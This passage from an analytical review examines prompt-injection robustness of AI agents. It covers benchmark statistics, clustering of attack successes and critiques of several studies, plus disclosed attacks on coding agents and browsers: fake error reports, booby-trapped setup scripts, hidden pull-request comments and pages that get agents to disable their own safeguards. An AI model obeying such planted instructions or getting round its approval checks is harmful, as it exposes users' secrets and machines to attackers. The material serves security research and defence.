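Competitions also skew comparisons between models, because participants tailor their attacks to the target models, which then do worse on a benchmark built from the results. Anthropic therefore reports only on models that weren't targets in the competitions, and it has dropped some older models from the comparison.

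In the first Arena, companies received the attacks that had worked on their own models. A developer that trained on them might score better on a benchmark built from later competitions, especially if participants reused their earlier methods, without becoming equally robust to new attacks. Any company that received the data could have benefited this way, so this doesn't explain Claude's lead by itself.

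### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the July card, an average of 3.1% of single tries against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 38%

The reported figure was 20.0%, about half that. The most likely reason is that successes cluster in some scenarios, as they did in the Arena. Suppose Sol was vulnerable in only six of the 28 scenarios, where each try had a 14.5% chance of success, and completely safe in the other 22. The average per try would still be about 3.1% (6/28 × 14.5%). Within 15 tries, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding in each of the six weak scenarios and no chance in the others, which averages to about 19%.

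The real pattern is surely less tidy, but any variation between scenarios shifts the result in the same direction, because extra tries add little where the attacker has already succeeded and nothing where success is impossible.

The gap widens with more tries. Anthropic previously used another Gray Swan benchmark, ART (Agent Red Teaming). On ART, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. Some of the benchmark's targets were evidently much harder to attack than average.

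Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a more extreme case. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its system card, lists an attack success rate on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark of 0.6% for one try and 4.8% for 100. If each try had an independent 0.6% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 45% of the time.

Clustering makes a model safer than the formula implies against an attacker faced with a random scenario. But an attacker who knows that an agent is vulnerable during one kind of task can plant injections where agents doing that task will read them, and the average across all scenarios then understates the risk.

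Scenario-level results from Anthropic's tests can't be compared directly, because the coding and computer-use tests allow 200 tries per scenario, the browser test allows ten, and the current benchmark results stop at 15.

### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described the model as a major improvement but called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". The system cards published since then suggest large gains, but the size of those gains is uncertain because the tests have changed.

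The improvement is clearest in computer use. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 with thinking on followed an injection in 17.8% of single tries. Within 200 tries, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the current test. Two months later, *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives Mythos Preview a rate of about 0.4% per try.

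Progress since then has been uneven. Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 7.14% in the July card, far above Mythos Preview's, and Fable 5 had 2.50% in September. Because the models did not all follow the same trend, a single line from Opus 4.6 down to Fable 5.1's 0.07% would be misleading. Still, the drop from 11 broken scenarios to two, with the same number of tries, is hard to attribute to chance. If Gray Swan also improved its attacker over that period, the true gain is larger than the drop shows.

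In coding, by contrast, the reported attack success rates rose. In February, none of the attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the 200-try test, according to VentureBeat. In June, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cited rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5 from the Fable 5 card. By September, Fable 5's rate was 9.70% against the earlier attacker and 86.87% against the stronger one.

Fallbacks explain only part of that rise. In September's test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5. If only 2.09% of attacks on Opus 4.8 had still succeeded, Fable 5's overall rate would have been about 2%. So even the earlier attacker had probably become stronger since June, or its scenarios harder. The rising rates in coding are better evidence that attackers improved than that models weakened, and the zero in February partly reflected a test that had become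 too easy.

The browser test also changed, from 148 scenarios in April to 129 in July and 110 in September. Opus 5's rate without safeguards was 3.70% in July and 2.09% in September, but the choice of scenarios could account for the entire difference. Comparisons between models within one card are much more reliable than comparisons between cards.

### Opus 5.5 and pasted text

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than Opus 5, but is weaker against instructions in text that users paste into their messages. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

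An employee might paste a supplier's long email into a request and ask for a summary. Any instruction in the email would then reach the model without the label that marks tool results, so a model trained to trust user messages more than tool results could give it too much weight. This is one plausible explanation for the pattern in Opus 5.5, though a developer could also cause it in other ways.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in its card, so those tests evidently didn't detect the weakness. A probe that inspects only tool results would also miss the pasted email. An action classifier might still help, since it checks what the agent is about to do, regardless of where the instruction came from.

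### What other developers publish

In early 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that published injection rates broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. This detail makes Anthropic easier to criticise. The 90.93% figure for Opus 5, the thinking error and the problem with fallbacks are public because Anthropic reported them in its system card.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI uses it to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wider release. The company says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure differences between them.

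OpenAI's July 2026 statement about saturated tests is consistent with Anthropic's card from the same month, which put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 tries. A model can resist the attacks in familiar tests and still fall for newer ones, as Opus 5 did in coding. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The figures above for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark come from Gray Swan's benchmark and were reported by Anthropic, a competitor. They measure those models on one set of attacks and don't show how well the companies' own products would protect a user.

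Claude's lead over the GPT models may also have narrowed since these cards appeared, given that GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's November challenge.

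## Whether published attacks still work on newer models

According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), frontier models have saturated benchmarks that use fixed injections since autumn 2025. Saban tested whether the techniques in earlier papers still work by writing new versions by hand and running them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### Zero successes in 140 runs

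Saban's benchmark, CUA-HandCrafted, has eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. Its 24 main tasks, such as submitting a leave request, each take several actions. The 56 injections fall into eight families, including fake login requests, attempts to extract data and messages claiming that the task is already finished. They appear in pop-ups, banners, hidden text or altered parts of the page. Each injection has a marker, such as a web address or an employee number, and a program checks whether the agent opens or types it.

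Of the benchmark's 793 runs, 635 used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Only 158 used the newer ones.

| Test on the newer models | Runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One injection from each of the eight families | 54, including 6 with no attack | 2 |
| Altered labels, fields and buttons | 40 | 0 |
| Four versions of the standing instructions, Sonnet 4.6 only | 24 | 0 |
| Handwritten versions of published techniques | 40 | 0 |

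The headline result of zero in 140 leaves out one task, checking a bank balance, which accounts for 18 runs and both successful attacks. Both times, the agent stopped early after a banner claimed that the task was complete. Saban excluded the task because the balance on the page had changed, so the scoring program expected the wrong answer. But that error affects only the scoring of the user's task, not whether the agent obeyed the banner, so two in 158, or 1.3%, is the safer figure.

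The older models were vulnerable to the same kind of message. In 564 runs of simpler, single-step tasks, attacks succeeded 6% to 7% of the time, almost always by claiming that the task was finished. These successes at least confirm that the program can detect a successful attack.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions told it to follow any notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not from warnings in its instructions. That is plausible, but each version of the instructions was tested in only six runs.

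### What zero in 140 rules out

Suppose every attack had the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance of seeing no successes in 140 runs would be

(1 − *p*)<sup>140</sup>

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.1%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this bound. Saban reports a bound of 2.6%, using a method that allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one. The same method gives 4.5% when the bank task is included.

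As in Anthropic's browser test, though, the runs were not really independent. The two newer models faced only about 30 different injections, and Saban tried most of them on both models. Counting injections instead of runs raises the upper bound to about 10%.

Even that bound covers only attacks like the ones tested. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on 1,024 tasks using injections collected mostly from live websites, then had an automated attacker revise each injection, with up to 64 tries per task. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks, and the attacker succeeded in 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 2% to 31%.

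If Chen and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5 on only 140 of those tasks, with the original wording, they would have had about an even chance of seeing no successes. Many of the later successes only changed the agent's answer to the user. When the attacker's goal was to change something outside the conversation, the success rate was 29% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Sonnet 5.

Saban also tried an automated attacker, which added random text to five injections and made five tries at each combination of injection and task. All 100 tries failed. But the attacker received only a success or failure result for each try, so repeated failures gave it no information for improving the next one. *RAISED* (2026) describes the same problem with another automated attacker and warns that a failed run is not evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks. Saban doesn't claim that it is, and in Anthropic's tests with up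 to 200 tries, some attacks still succeed against newer models.

### The audit of earlier papers

Saban compared these results with six earlier papers and argues that the headline attack success rates in those papers, mostly between 42% and 98%, come mainly from retired models and from the weakest model each paper tested. The six include RL-Hammer, which trains a model to write injections; TRAP, which tests persuasive content on web pages; and MUZZLE, an automated attacker for web agents.

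| Earlier work | Headline ASR | Saban's version on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98% on GPT-4o; 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 of 40 |
| WASP | 58.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 of 40 |
| TRAP | 25% on average across six models | 0 of 40 |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 60% on Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested |
| MUZZLE | No single figure | 0 of 2 |
| Pop-ups | 86% | 1 of 30, counting attempts |

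The audit shows that a headline attack rate can mislead when quoted without the model it was tested on. WASP's 58.3% can also mislead because it includes attacks that only began to divert the agent. Its rate for completed attacks was between 0% and 17%.

The comparison with newer models is weak because each published technique had only about four runs. The three "0 of 40" entries all refer to the same 40 runs, which covered ten injections. For each paper, only one of those injections is labelled as an imitation. Zero successes in four runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 50%.

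Some published attacks also work on models that are neither retired nor weak. RL-Hammer achieved a 72% attack success rate against GPT-5, which Saban reports in the bibliography but omits from the audit table. RedTeamCUA's attack success rate was higher on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Saban says that four of the six papers rely on both a retired model and unreleased injections, so nobody can reproduce their numbers. But the audit table lists at least some of the models from three of those papers as still available in April 2026. It also lists RedTeamCUA's injections as unreleased, although Xiong and colleagues later ran the original injection on newer models.

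The paper attributes the gap between the earlier success rates and the new rate of zero mainly to wording. In this view, reinforcement learning finds strange phrasing that safety training doesn't cover, while handwritten attacks resemble ones that models have learned to reject. But Saban changed both the wording and the models, so the comparison can't separate their effects. RedTeamCUA reached its high rates with a handwritten template, so optimized wording can't explain them.

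Some old attacks still work with little or no optimization. When Saban reran VPI-Bench's public chat messages and emails on the two newer models, the agents began to follow the injection in 5 of 20 cases. In most of these, the agent went to an outside site, where a login page stopped it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports tests on GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B with attacks based on WASP and RedTeamCUA. None of the WASP attacks on the forum succeeded, but RedTeamCUA's attacks succeeded in at least two-thirds of tasks for each model when the injection was in a PDF shared through ownCloud.

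### The same models in a coding agent

Saban ran a second benchmark, SkillBench, on the same two models. It tests attacks delivered through skill files, documents that give a coding agent instructions and commands for a particular kind of work. A developer asks for something ordinary, such as saving and uploading recent changes, but the skill file also directs the agent to send secrets or the whole repository to an attacker. A language model judges whether the attack succeeded.

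The best attack method against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 runs, and the best against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. The average success rate across methods was 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for GPT-5.4.

Saban's average for Sonnet 4.6 combines one method that succeeded in all 40 of its runs with two that failed in all 80 of theirs. One of the two that failed was the method that worked best against GPT-5.4. The public release contains 54 methods, but the comparison uses only three for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-5.4, so the averages depend heavily on which methods Saban chose.

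Saban argues that developers have trained models more thoroughly to resist attacks in browsers than attacks on coding agents. In an Anthropic browser test that the paper cites, the scenario-level attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6.

Uneven training may be only part of the explanation. A coding agent is supposed to follow a skill file its user installed, but has no such reason to obey a banner on a web page. Saban replies that both cases involve an honest user and a hostile third party, and that if they differ, developers should report results for each separately. That is a good argument for separate reporting, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference.

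### OS-Blind: harm from harmless requests

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on OS-Blind, their benchmark of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction looks harmless and the harm comes from something in the environment or from the outcome of the task. Eleven of the systems caused harm in more than 90% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when it carried out steps planned by GPT-5 in a multi-agent system called CoAct-1.

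Ding and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but many of the tasks have no injected instruction. The table groups their 12 categories by what goes wrong.

| Source of the harm | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone | With GPT-5 planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pop-up with an injected instruction | 50 | 94% | 90% |
| A fake site that collects personal details | 64 | 75% | 98% |
| Harmful code, scripts or system changes | 59 | 54% | 86% |
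| Private data sent to outsiders | 25 | 92% | 100% |
| Illegal content or risky financial sites | 45 | 80% | 89% |
| Fraud, unfair contracts, false information or harassment | 57 | 58% | 95% |

Only the 50 pop-up tasks, one in six of the total, are designed to interrupt the user's task with an injected instruction. Some of the others also contain an attacker's instructions, in a scam email or a project's setup notes, but in those the user has usually asked the agent to follow them, so the agent can cause harm while doing what the user asked.

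The remaining tasks mostly test whether the agent notices that it should stop or warn the user. In one, the user asks the agent to sign a lease without reading it. In another, the user wants ideas for making money on a betting site. A few requests are hard to call harmless, such as changing the amount on a receipt from £10 to £8,500 for a sample expense report.

The multi-agent system did slightly better on pop-ups, so the whole increase came from the other 250 tasks, where the rate rose from 69% to 93%. The overall rate was still 91% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, so the increase didn't depend on GPT-5.

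### Why the agents went along

Ding and colleagues think that dividing a task into small steps hides its purpose from the model that carries them out. To test this, they took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but that CoAct-1 had not refused in any of three runs. Claude caused harm in 28% of the tasks when given the original requests again, and in 79% when given CoAct-1's list of steps instead. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, because they chose tasks that CoAct-1 had never refused, but the comparison supports their explanation.

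The planner did better when it handed over larger pieces of work. Of 80 test tasks, it refused five when each piece allowed two actions and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once. A complete plan makes it easier to see that the user is about to enter bank details on a suspicious site.

When the Claude models worked alone, they almost always refused at the first step or not at all. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models check for danger at the start and then concentrate on finishing. Another possible reason is that the models had already refused the obviously dangerous tasks, leaving those whose danger was harder to recognise.

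Records of individual runs show that both Claude models ran setup scripts without opening them, because the project's notes described them as routine. Claude 4.5 Opus recognised a betting site and wrote the strategy guide anyway. It was better than Sonnet at spotting false pop-ups, though, clicking to accept them in 44% of tasks compared with Sonnet's 94%.

A warning in the standing instructions helped Opus more than Sonnet. On 50 tasks where Opus had caused harm in every run, the warning cut its harm rate to 50%, while Sonnet's fell from 98% to 84%.

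### How both results can hold

In CUA-HandCrafted, the attacker's goal differs from the user's, so an agent that sticks closely to its task will usually resist. In most OS-Blind tasks, sticking to the task causes the harm. Saban suggests that the newer models tend to ignore anything unrelated to the user's request, which would protect them in CUA-HandCrafted but not in most OS-Blind tasks.

Saban similarly argues in a reply to OS-Blind that the two benchmarks test different threats, so a high attack success rate on one doesn't refute a zero rate on the other. Saban overlooks the 50 pop-up tasks, which do test injection. But those pop-ups were also harder to spot, because a language model wrote each one to fit what the agent was doing. An attack counted as successful once the agent clicked the button accepting the pop-up's claim, even though the click only closed the pop-up.

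The counting method also differs, but this explains little of the gap. OS-Blind counts a task as harmful if any of three runs causes harm, as Liao and colleagues did. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm at least once in 48% of tasks and in all three runs in 30%, so its single-run rate must be between 36% and 42%, still far above zero.

The choice of models probably matters more. The two studies tested different models, and the Claude models in OS-Blind predate the sharp drop that Anthropic measured between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Both studies reran VPI-Bench, where Ding and colleagues recorded an ASR of 65% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Saban found attempts in 6 of 50 cases on the newer models. The harnesses and scoring differed, but a gap this large suggests that the newer models are harder to mislead with these attacks.

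*SEAM* (2026), a later benchmark of harm from harmless requests, avoids comparing raw rates between benchmarks because they count different harms. It also points out a limit in one of OS-Blind's comparisons. Ding and colleagues found that agents caused much less harm when the instructions were openly malicious, but they had rewritten each instruction completely, so other changes in the wording could explain some of the difference.

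*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated past security incidents and ran them on five models. Twelve published injection attacks on commercial products caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. On all five models, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than those with untrusted instructions. For GPT-5.6-Luna, incidents in which the agent had unchecked authority caused harm 32% of the time, compared with 7% for untrusted instructions. Harm most often occurred because the task itself called for the harmful step or because the agent never saw the danger.

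## Flaws disclosed in commercial coding agents

A security researcher who studies a commercial product usually publishes one attack that works, rather than measuring how often many attacks succeed, as a benchmark does. The company then decides what to change. Many of these disclosures concern coding agents. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) described flaws that the researcher Ari Marzouk had found over six months in Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and other coding tools. Twenty-four of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

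OffSeq's *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* divides Marzouk's attacks into three stages. An injection gets past the model's defenses, the agent makes a tool call that needs no approval, and the call triggers an ordinary code editor feature in a harmful way. Marzouk says the makers of these tools treated the editor's features as safe because those features had existed for years. A company can fix the third stage by changing the feature. In most of the 2026 disclosures below, the agent used its tools normally, so there was less to fix.

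### A fake error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Many reports come from visitors' browsers, so a site's public code contains a key that lets anyone submit reports but not read them. Developers can connect Sentry to a coding agent through MCP and ask the agent to fix the latest errors.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described an attack through this channel and named the attack agentjacking. Tenet submitted fake reports with a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving an error. When a developer asked for help with unresolved errors, the agent took the section as genuine advice and ran a shell command that downloaded a package and executed it with the developer's permissions. Tenet controlled the package and used it only for testing, but a malicious one could have read the access keys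 stored on the developer's machine.

According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the attack worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. Tenet published three headline figures, which count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Those with a public Sentry key that would accept a fake report | How many of them connect a coding agent to Sentry |
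| More than 100 organisations | Those where an agent ran the test package | How many agents read a fake report and didn't run it |
| 85% | Successful attacks in controlled tests | The number of runs and the models used |

News reports disagree about which agents the 85% success rate covers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. Neither gives the number of runs, so the precision of the rate is unknown. Seventeen successes in 20 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%, but 850 in 1,000 would give 83% to 87%.

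The second figure is better evidence of risk in practice because those agents belonged to real organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion. It still isn't a success rate. If Tenet had sent a fake report to all 2,388 exposed organisations, agents at about 4% of them would have run the package, but many of the others might never have asked an agent about their errors.

Some coverage also overstates the harm. *Agentjacking* (2026), a guide for Codex users, states that the attack exposed credentials at more than 100 organisations. Hackread reports only that agents ran Tenet's validation code, and that the same technique could expose secrets if an attacker used a malicious package. Running a stranger's code is serious, but the exposure of credentials is inferred from it.

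#### Why warnings didn't help

Tenet also told the agents, in their standing instructions and in skill files, to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the package. Tenet's co-founder Barak Sternberg told TechSpective (2026) that an agent investigating an error treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation rather than as something an outsider supplied. The agent therefore doesn't apply a warning about outside data to the fix.

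That explanation is plausible, and it fits StakeBench, where injections close to the user's aim succeeded most often. But it is an interpretation of the agents' behaviour that Tenet did not test separately. The reports also give no success rates with and without the warnings. In RedTeamCUA, a similar warning stopped about half the attacks on two agents, so a warning can reduce the risk even if some attacks still succeed.

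#### Sentry's response

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on June 3. Callahan reports that Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests, but an attacker could get around it with different wording.

Sentry has a reasonable case, because its service exists to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers and it cannot check whether an error happened. It could label the parts of a report that outsiders can write, but the label would help only if the agent took it into account. Callahan cites VentureBeat's reporting that Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira have the same weakness.

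Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't solve the problem alone, because it can't see what a customer's agent does with the data. The model's developer can't either, because telling a legitimate new package from a malicious one often takes knowledge of the customer's business. Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed on who was responsible for which part of security.

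Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its launch on June 17, eight days after Tenet published the attack. Tenet's claim that the attack is "invisible to every security control" is too broad. Firewalls and anti-malware programs may detect nothing unusual, because the developer's own agent is taking actions it has permission to take. But a rule against downloading unapproved packages would have stopped the test package, regardless of how the agent assessed it.

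### A clean-looking repository

Agentjacking depends on a connector, but the attack demonstrated in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) needed only a public repository. Hall and Engelbrecht work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, and published their demonstration on June 25.

In their example, a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's notes described a first-time setup command, and the program showed an error until someone ran that command. Claude Code installed the requirements, encountered the error and ran the setup command, as the error message advised. A script behind that command fetched further commands from a source the attacker controlled and executed them. The attacker gained an interactive command line under the developer's account, while the developer saw two lines of ordinary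 setup messages.

This attack shows that an agent can run a setup command without looking at what the command does. Hall and Engelbrecht overstate how hard the attack is to detect when they say that no scanner or human reviewer would catch it because the harmful command never appears in the repository. The repository does contain a script that runs whatever it receives from outside, which a careful reviewer would question. Claude Code could also have opened the script.

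A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have suffered the same harm. In that respect, the demonstration resembles an ordinary software supply-chain attack, in which people install a program someone has tampered with. As in the OS-Blind tasks with unopened setup scripts, the agent did what its user wanted, so training it to stick to the user's request would not have helped. But delegating the work removes one chance to catch the problem, since a person installing the project might have glanced at the script.

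An attacker with access to the command line could, among other things, obtain any secrets in the developer's working environment and a way to return to the machine later, as Hall and Engelbrecht point out.

The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Claude Code and don't report the model version, number of runs, permission settings or any reply from Anthropic. They write that the developer didn't have to approve any suspicious command, which could mean that Claude Code never requested approval, or that it requested approval for a command that looked normal.

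### A comment that only the agent reads

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a description for reviewers. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, that description can include an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display. An agent that receives the underlying text still reads the comment.

On July 21, 2026, Manifold Security published an attack that uses this difference, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026). When a reviewer asks a coding agent to look at the pull request, the agent reads instructions in the hidden comment to fetch data from other projects and leak it. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) also describes the agent using a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

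The reviewer's permissions matter more here than in the first two attacks. Someone who submits a pull request may have access to one project, while the reviewer may have access to many. The injection lets the submitter use the reviewer's access. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Azure DevOps can check every request correctly and still return the data, because the agent is acting for a reviewer who is allowed to see it.

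Manifold's proof of concept shows that an agent can carry data across that boundary. The attack can work only if the attacker is able to submit a pull request and the reviewer has both a connected agent and wider access.

This flaw is also easier to reduce than the one in Sentry. *Invisible Ink* describes it as a gap in a protection Microsoft had already built. Software can remove hidden comments before the agent reads a description, and a reviewer would lose little, but this would not stop an injection in the visible text. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* covers an attack by researcher Aonan Guan that used pull request titles, issue text and ordinary comments. The attack affected Anthropic's security reviewer for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, and it could return stolen keys to the attacker through a GitHub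 comment.

### Browsers inside coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can test a web page it is building or look up documentation. The browser also loads pages written by strangers into a program that can access the developer's files.

Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reported on November 2 that researchers had found a class of flaws, called EMBRACE, in the built-in browsers of Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. According to Smith, a malicious page could steal credentials, access local files and get an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

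These effects may have different causes. A page can sometimes steal credentials or read files through a browser bug without misleading the model, but it has to influence the model to get an agent to turn off its safeguards. The cause affects what a success rate would mean, because a browser bug usually works whenever the right conditions are present, until the company fixes it, while an injection may work on one run and fail on the next. A new version of the model can also make an injection more or less likely to work.

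The last effect is the most worrying for anyone relying on approval prompts. Coding tools often store their permission rules in files, and coding agents edit files as part of their work. If the agent can edit those rules, one successful injection could remove the prompt that would have stopped the next harmful call. A harness can prevent this by letting only the user edit its settings.

### Files that agents are supposed to obey

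Coding agents are meant to obey other documents besides skill files. Many repositories have an AGENTS.md, which explains how to build and test the project and what conventions to follow. Claude Code's version is CLAUDE.md. An agent that ignored these files would keep making mistakes that the developers had already warned it about.

A planted instruction can look exactly like a legitimate one. A line that tells the agent to run a certain script before every test may be good advice or an attack, depending on what the script does. The wording alone often can't settle which it is, so the file's history is more useful. The agent has good reason to follow a file that the user's own team wrote and reviewed, but much less reason to follow one that came with a project the user just downloaded or that a stranger changed in a pull request. The model receives only the text unless the harness also supplies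 that history.

Even a trustworthy author should have limited authority. A project's developers can reasonably decide how to format its code, but they have no reason to tell an agent to read a user's personal files. An agent could accept instructions about the project and check with the user about anything else. Some attacks would still succeed, because installing packages and running scripts are normal parts of working on a project.

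Tenable, a security company, describes a related risk in the files that configure the harness. Claude Code and Gemini CLI support hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. A malicious settings file differs from a clean one only in the command it names. Tenable adds that most teams treat these files as personal preferences and rarely review them as carefully as the code they ship. Because the harness runs hooks directly, this isn't strictly prompt injection, and a model's resistance to injections doesn't protect against it.

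### What approval prompts miss

An approval prompt works well when the proposed call clearly doesn't fit the task. If an agent fixing a spelling mistake asks to upload a folder of passwords, most users would refuse.

In the disclosed attacks, the agent's tool calls matched the developer's task. A developer investigating an error would expect the agent to run a diagnostic program, and one setting up a project would expect it to run the setup command. The approval prompt might have shown either command in full without revealing anything wrong, because the harmful code was in the package or script that the command ran.

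Permission rules can have the same weakness. A Claude Code user can allow every command that begins with `npm run`, but these commands start scripts defined in a file in the repository, so the repository's author decides what the approved commands do. The rule is reasonable for a team's own project but much riskier for a stranger's.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will actually run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. This would have exposed their attack to a developer who read the preview. The harness would have to run exactly what it had displayed, though, since the attacker can change the outside content at any time. Long previews would also bring back much of the reading that people use agents to avoid.

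Telling the user where a command came from may be more practical. The question "Run this diagnostic package?" is hard to answer, but it becomes easier if the prompt adds that the package's name comes from an error report anyone could have submitted. To do this reliably, the harness would have to track which outside text influenced each call, which is difficult once the model has combined material from several sources.

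The MCP specification recommends that a person confirm each tool call, but Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (2025) says that many users choose "always allow" for convenience, though it gives no figure. That choice also approves future calls, including any that the agent makes after it reads an injection. Automated pipelines, where Tenet's attack also worked, may have nobody available to confirm calls.

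The Codex result shows why any report of an attack should include the permission settings. Codex asks before using the network by default, and Tenet's test package had to be downloaded from a public registry. If that default covered the download, someone either approved it or had already relaxed the settings. Readers need to know which happened to tell whether the attack succeeded despite an approval prompt or without triggering one.

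The Codex guide suggests blocking all network access except to a short list of sites, but its sample list includes the public registry that supplied Tenet's package. The guide also offers a script that looks for suspicious commands when the agent calls the Sentry connector. The script runs before the call, so it checks the agent's request and not the fake report that comes back.

Tenet's free settings for Cursor and Claude Code require approval before any command. But according to Forkast, their main protection is a network limit that blocks the download of a malicious package and the sending of stolen data. Tenet evidently doesn't expect approval prompts alone to stop the attack.

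### One success and a success rate

A working demonstration shows that, at least once, with some version of the product and some settings, a stranger's text led to a harmful tool call. A company can't rebut this by citing a low average attack success rate on a benchmark, because the benchmark may not include the attack route the researchers found.

A single reported success usually shows only that the attack's success rate is above zero, because researchers usually revise an attack until it works and publish that version. Success would be stronger evidence if the researcher had written one injection and tried it only once. If the true rate were below 5%, that result would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of occurring, so a very low rate would be unlikely.

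Researchers have measured very different attack success rates for coding agents. Tenet's 85% is close to the 91% that the stronger attacker in Anthropic's September tests reached against Opus 5. But when *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recreated published attacks, they caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions.

Part of that range comes from differences between the attackers. Anthropic's attackers had trained at length on the test scenarios, while the recreated attacks were already public, so developers had time to train against them. A recreation may also lose some detail that made the original work. The low figure is therefore good evidence that published attacks work less well on newer models, but weaker evidence about how well a new attack would work. Tenet's figure has the opposite problem, because the company measured an attack it had just designed to succeed.

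Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can easily reach many agents. Two successes in 180 sessions is about 1.1%. If one agent at each of the 2,388 organisations Tenet identified read one fake report, and the attack worked at that rate, about 27 agents would run the attacker's code.

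## Flaws disclosed in AI browsers, and injections found on the open web

Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading what the user has open on another. For example, code on a forum page can't read the email the user has open in another tab.

A browser agent can get around that barrier without breaking the rule. It reads the forum page, opens the mail site, where the user is already logged in, and copies what it finds into a form on the forum. The model carries the information in its context, so no code crosses from one site to the other. The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026) describes this access as both the purpose of AI browsers and the problem with them.

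### BioShocking: a puzzle that ends in a private repository

The security company LayerX devised an attack it named BioShocking, after a video game with a brainwashed hero. Mascellino (2026) reported it on June 24 in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

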